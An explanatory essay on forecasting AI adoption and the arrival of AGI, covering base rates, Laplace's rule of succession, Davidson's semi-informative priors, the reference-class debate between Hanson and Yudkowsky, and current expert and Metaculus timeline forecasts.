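Widespread adoption doesn't guarantee the expected benefit either. In 2001 Medicare began to pay more for mammograms that doctors read with the help of an early form of AI, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. A forecast of rapid adoption would have been right, and so would a forecast of no change in cancer detection.

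AI has spread faster where these obstacles are weak. Machines make 94% of content-moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. Software engineers at an AI company can start using a new model immediately, test its code automatically and correct most mistakes easily, which helps explain why AI's share of Anthropic's code rose so fast.

### Fast growth from a small base

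A slow-moving average can hide a small effect that is growing quickly. Suppose AI has reduced employment by 0.1%, and that the reduction doubles every year. After two years it would be 0.4%, close to the 0.3% it would reach by growing 0.1 percentage points a year. After six years it would be 6.4%, compared with 0.7% under the steady growth. A no-change forecast of employment would look accurate for the first few years in either case, so its success up to 2026 is weak evidence about 2030.

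Figures for the part of the economy that is changing show the change earlier, but they can be hard to extrapolate. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. A no-change forecast made in September 2025 would have been a third too low. If rides kept growing by 50% a year, they would increase 7.6-fold in five years.

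But growth had slowed by then. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above their April peak, and at that pace they would increase about 2.5-fold in five years. Total rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second quarter's, so a no-change forecast beat any forecast of growth. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, which probably reduced the total, and in August the state approved a large expansion of its service area. The cars also still need human help, which Waymo's remote staff gave about four times per 100 rides.

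According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects gradual change in radiology, with employment growing by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations. Gans finds radiologists' success reassuring about other jobs, because radiology seemed especially easy to automate. But most of the evidence comes from tools that each look for one condition. A more general model could remove that limitation without changing radiology's rules on payment, approval and liability. Many other office jobs don't have such rules.

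## What base rates say about when AGI will arrive

Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Every predicted date that has passed was wrong, so a forecaster who answered "not this year" every year would have a perfect record. But base rates calculated from that record still give about a 2% to 25% chance of AGI by 2050, and most current forecasts are much higher.

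### The record of failed predictions

The case for expecting no AGI soon requires no knowledge of AI. For 70 years, well-informed people have given detailed reasons why AGI was near, and they have always been wrong. Other predicted transformations, such as supersonic air travel and driverless cars, also came late or not at all. The earlier arguments for AGI sounded convincing, as today's may, but a forecaster who ignored them all would have done better than the experts.

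The early predictions came from leaders of the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known cases in more detail, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the philosopher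 Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. It found that experts were generally overconfident.

This record is a good reason to distrust experts' dates, but weaker evidence that AGI is far away. Simon's prediction had failed by 1986, and would have failed whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or 2130. If people in every decade say that AI is about 20 years away, their predictions contain almost no information about when it will arrive.

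The famous failed predictions are also a biased sample, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to announce it. Donald Michie surveyed a much larger group of computer scientists in the early 1970s, and most of them correctly did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that the event has the same unknown chance each time, treats every possible value of that chance as equally likely at first, and then adjusts for the record. If an event has failed to happen for n years, the chance that it happens next year is

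1 ÷ (n + 2)

and the chance that it happens within the next k years is

k ÷ (n + k + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from the Dartmouth conference, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, that AGI arrives in the next year, and a 24/95 chance, or about 25%, that it arrives in the 24 years to 2050. The chance of AGI by a given year reaches 50% in 2097, about as far after 2026 as the Dartmouth conference was before it.

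Someone who knew only that AI research had failed to produce AGI for 70 years should therefore not answer "never", or even give a very low probability of AGI by 2050. For any deadline before 2097, they should still consider it more likely that AGI won't arrive in time, but with less confidence the later the deadline is.

The rule was obviously far too optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each trial lasts. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The initial optimism is a much bigger problem than the choice of trial length, which hardly matters after 70 years. Counting months instead of years still gives about 25% by 2050.

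### Davidson's version

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the form of Laplace's rule but replaced the 50% chance in the first year with a lower one. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next k years is

k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. (The formula uses Davidson's usual setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate.) To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes:

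- **Technologies that a serious research field is trying to build.** Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson's cautious estimate was 1/300 and the optimistic one 1/50.
- **Technologies that transform work and society.** These are so rare that the chance should be below 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** The AI Impacts data on how long conjectures stay open gives about 1/170.

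Davidson considered all this evidence weak and favoured a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. The next table applies the formula to the 70 years up to 2026.

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance in the next year | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 25% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 6% | 12% | 30% |
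| 1/300 | 0.3% | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The starting assumption matters far more than the 70 years of failure. Someone who began with a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year would now put the yearly chance at 1/370, only slightly lower. Davidson concluded that a very low probability of AGI has to come mainly from believing, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions do little to support that belief.

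The formula also leaves out what AI systems have learned to do. Davidson describes the method as a forecast for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Between the 2021 report and late 2026, AI learned to write most of the code at a leading company and solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, but the formula counts those years only as more years without AGI, which lowers the yearly chance. Davidson warned in 2021 that the near-term estimates were probably too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By the same reasoning, the progress since then means the estimates could now be too low.

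### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI with powerful computers is more likely to produce AGI than a year in the 1950s. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as a trial. The other counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far.

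To compare the definitions, Davidson assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. If AI research had grown at that rate, counting researchers would give the same answer as counting years. But AI research had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a typical field. The next table uses Davidson's central assumptions to convert the trials into years of typical research.

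| What counts as a trial | Equivalent years, 1956–2020 | Equivalent years, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% more research | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 1% more computing power, slow growth | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| 1% more computing power, fast growth | 193 | 69 | 13% |

Faster growth in research adds future trials, which raises the probability of AGI, but it also adds failed past trials, which lowers it. With a first-year chance as low as 1/300, the past failures lower the probability only slightly, so the first effect is larger. If research continued to grow by 11% a year, the chance of AGI between 2026 and 2050 would be about 11%, compared with 6% when each calendar year counts as one trial.

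The two rows for computing power assume different levels of spending. In Davidson's slow case, the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036, and in his fast case it costs $100 billion. Because chips also get cheaper, computing power grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year in the slow case and 2.5 in the fast case. AI companies' total computing power has recently grown three- to fourfold a year. If their largest training runs grew equally fast, both of Davidson's assumptions were too low.

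Davidson's overall estimate for computing power was 15%, because he gave half the weight to models that leave out most of the early failures, counting only from when computers were roughly as powerful as a brain. Averaging over all the methods gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A sceptic could start counting much earlier, since people have always tried to save labour, but this lowers the estimate only slightly if early years are given less weight. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year with computers. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the thousands of early years counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the estimate for 2036 then rose to about 3%, compared with the original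 4%.

Another objection is that AGI requires many separate abilities, so the chance of achieving it should have been very low at first and higher later. Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into independent parts while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with 100 parts.

### Which past cases are comparable

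The economist Robin Hanson and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about whether any reference class is good enough to forecast AGI. Forecasters call the use of reference classes the "outside view", as opposed to the "inside view", which works through the details of the case.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2005) proposed collecting cases in which someone predicted an unprecedented event and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who invents a category after thinking about the answer will choose one that supports it, and he gave predictions by people whose names end in "n" as an example of an arbitrary category. Hanson answered that detailed reasoning is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it, just as simple linear models often beat expert judgment.

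Yudkowsky developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Students asked when they will finish an assignment typically expect to be done many days early, then finish the day before the deadline. Asking when they finished their last few assignments gives a much better forecast. Yudkowsky accepts this because the next assignment resembles the past ones as much as they resemble each other, and students bring the same habits to each.

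AGI has no such set of past cases, and people disagree about which loose comparison to use. One blogger grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with the start of farming and industry. Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, which suggest that forecasts that the future will resemble the past will be far too conservative. He calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a different reference class.

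Hanson's comparisons show how much the choice matters. In one, he asked AI researchers how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability over the past 20 years. They generally said less than 10% of the way, and only one reported that progress was speeding up, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. At that rate, human-level AI would be more than a century away. A later extrapolation from Hanson's survey gave 372 years, but the same calculation with answers from a larger survey gave 36.

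In another comparison, Hanson divides history into eras of growth. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives his argument that a few rare innovations, such as those behind farming and industry, each greatly sped up growth, so another could do the same. The figures below are Hanson's, as Yudkowsky quotes them, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Era | Began | Time to double | Doublings before the next era |
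|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 16 |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 7 |
| Industry | 1730 | 58 years, falling to 15 | 5 to 20 so far |

The economy may already have doubled as many times in the industrial era as it did in earlier eras, so this comparison gives little reason to expect the industrial era to last another century. Hanson extrapolated that in the next era the economy could double every week or two. His two outside views therefore suggest either a wait of a century or more, or a sudden change at almost any time.

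Hanson has favoured the longer wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compares the current AI boom with earlier ones and puts AI at least a century away. He argues that progress usually comes from many small improvements, so AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. More recently, he told The Blaze in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150.

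Hanson also denied that he was using the outside view to end the discussion. In his reply to Yudkowsky's essay, he described the inside and outside views as a continuum and said the real question was how well grounded each side's concepts were. He argued that Yudkowsky's concepts of "intelligence" and "self-improving" should face the same scrutiny, including how well others had used them to make predictions.

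Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the term "outside view" has become too vague to be useful. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists very different methods that people call by that name, including extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. His impression is that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he thinks the good record of reference classes gives the other methods undeserved credibility. He wants people to name the method they are using, and cites Davidson's four reference classes as an example of the original meaning. A critical reviewer replied that the broad distinction is still useful and that people misuse many good terms.

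Open mathematics problems met Yudkowsky's conditions for a good reference class until AI made it possible to attempt them seriously with little effort. For AGI, we similarly need to know whether the next 20 years will resemble the past 70, which we can't learn by counting past failures.

### A rule that is right until the last year

In his essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts study its lava and sometimes raise false alarms. Their rivals secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The rock is right year after year, so the queen promotes the rivals until no honest experts remain, and the volcano then erupts without warning.

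The two groups would be hard to tell apart by their scores. Suppose warning signs appear in 2% of years, and 80% of eruptions come in those years. An honest expert would give a 4% chance of eruption in years with signs and 0.02% in other years. Over the very long run, the expert's average Brier score would be only 3% lower than the rock's. The rock would score better in every year without an eruption, and there is a 61% chance that the volcano stays quiet for 500 years. Yet the expert's estimate would be 200 times higher than usual before four out of five eruptions.

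"No AGI this year" is a rule of the same kind, and its record will be perfect until AGI arrives. Its 70 correct forecasts are strong evidence against a constant 5% chance of AGI each year since 1956, because 70 years without AGI would then have had a probability of only 3%. They are weak evidence against a high chance that began recently. If the chance had been zero through 2020 and 10% a year from 2021, the same record would have had a probability of 53%.

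Alexander also warns against counting the same rule several times. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after several experts agree. If the experts all relied on the same rule, their agreement adds no information.

### Current forecasts

Current forecasts for AGI differ widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the Metaculus forecast, which has nearly 2,000 responses. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The earliest date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest forecast by the group behind *AI 2027*.

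| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | AI can beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
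| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI by a four-part definition | 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining that with the median forecast for the date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. AGI also counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it exists, which could take time. Even so, 40% is far above the 6% in Davidson's central case and the 25% from Laplace's rule.

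Although Erdil forecasts a distant date, he gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development for long with limited computing power and data. Patel has moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

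The 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which might still be unable to do many other jobs. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group has also changed its forecasts repeatedly. It moved its forecast to 2027 after METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

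In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) expects AI's effects to resemble those of earlier technologies unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This forecast could hold even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived early, because a company could build one long before most workplaces changed.

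### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent progress on AI benchmarks, which suggests that their AGI dates may also be too late. How much too late depends on what AGI requires beyond the abilities that benchmarks measure well. Suppose someone in 2026 expects AGI in 2050. If all the necessary progress is twice as fast as they assumed, AGI arrives in 2038. If half of the 24 years is for abilities that benchmarks measure badly, and only the other half goes twice as fast, AGI arrives in 2044.

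One of the panel's intermediate forecasts already looks too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 196 days, METR's slowest estimate, it would reach eight hours in August 2027. It would have to double only every 560 days or so to take until the start of 2030. The 196-day estimate is for the 50% time horizon, but the gap between 196 and 560 days is large.

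Panellists' longer-term views have moved much less than benchmark scores. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small changes may be reasonable if benchmarks are a poor guide to impact, but forecasters could also be reacting too slowly.

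Converting a benchmark trend into a date requires a judgment about what score would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) tries to estimate when AI will be so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed this would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months.

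Going from a time horizon of 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, or roughly 57 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 42 months at 4. Requiring three working years instead would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is earlier than steady four-month doublings imply, presumably because his model lets growth speed up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They also began using other evidence, including how much AI speeds up programmers.

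The gap between benchmarks and real ability can also be smaller than forecasters expect. Todd gave a 7% forecast on the Millennium Problems partly because he thought AI might solve difficult mathematics problems with known answers well before it could produce new ideas. AI produced new results much sooner than he expected. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which AI remained too weak or too expensive would delay AGI.

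When Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, they calculated that the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay, before counting any help from AI. By November, however, METR's estimates implied that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. A forecaster who had stretched the timetable by a constant factor would not have predicted this speedup.

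The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether accurate short-run forecasters hold different views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. This result gives no reason to trust one side's long-run views because of its overall short-run score.

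The finding is less informative about AGI dates because the accuracy score covered all subjects, not just AI, and the long-run questions were about catastrophe. Someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a disaster. Testing whether accurate AI forecasters also give better AGI dates would require a score for AI questions alone, and then an outcome for the AGI question.

One such outcome is due in 2030, the deadline for the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%. For the eight years from 2022, Laplace's rule gives 11% and Davidson's central case gives 2%. The specialists' forecast was close to that of Laplace's rule, which is based only on past failure, while the superforecasters' was below even that of Davidson's much more cautious version.

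Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier, but they may not keep doing so. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026 their median forecast was 2033, but that was two years later than it had been a year before. If forecasters use all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go, much as with a market price. Forecasters have repeatedly erred in the same direction on benchmarks, which suggests that many of them don't use all the evidence, but a forecaster who has already corrected for those errors should not correct for them again.

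The remaining disagreement is largely about how much weight to give the old base rate. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6% chance by 2050 if the conditions of the past 70 years still apply, as in Davidson's central case, and an 80% chance (an invented figure) if AI has changed those conditions. To match the expert panel's 40% forecast, they would need to believe there is a 46% chance that conditions have changed. If they put that chance at 10%, their forecast would be 13%, and if they put it at 90%, their forecast would be 73%.
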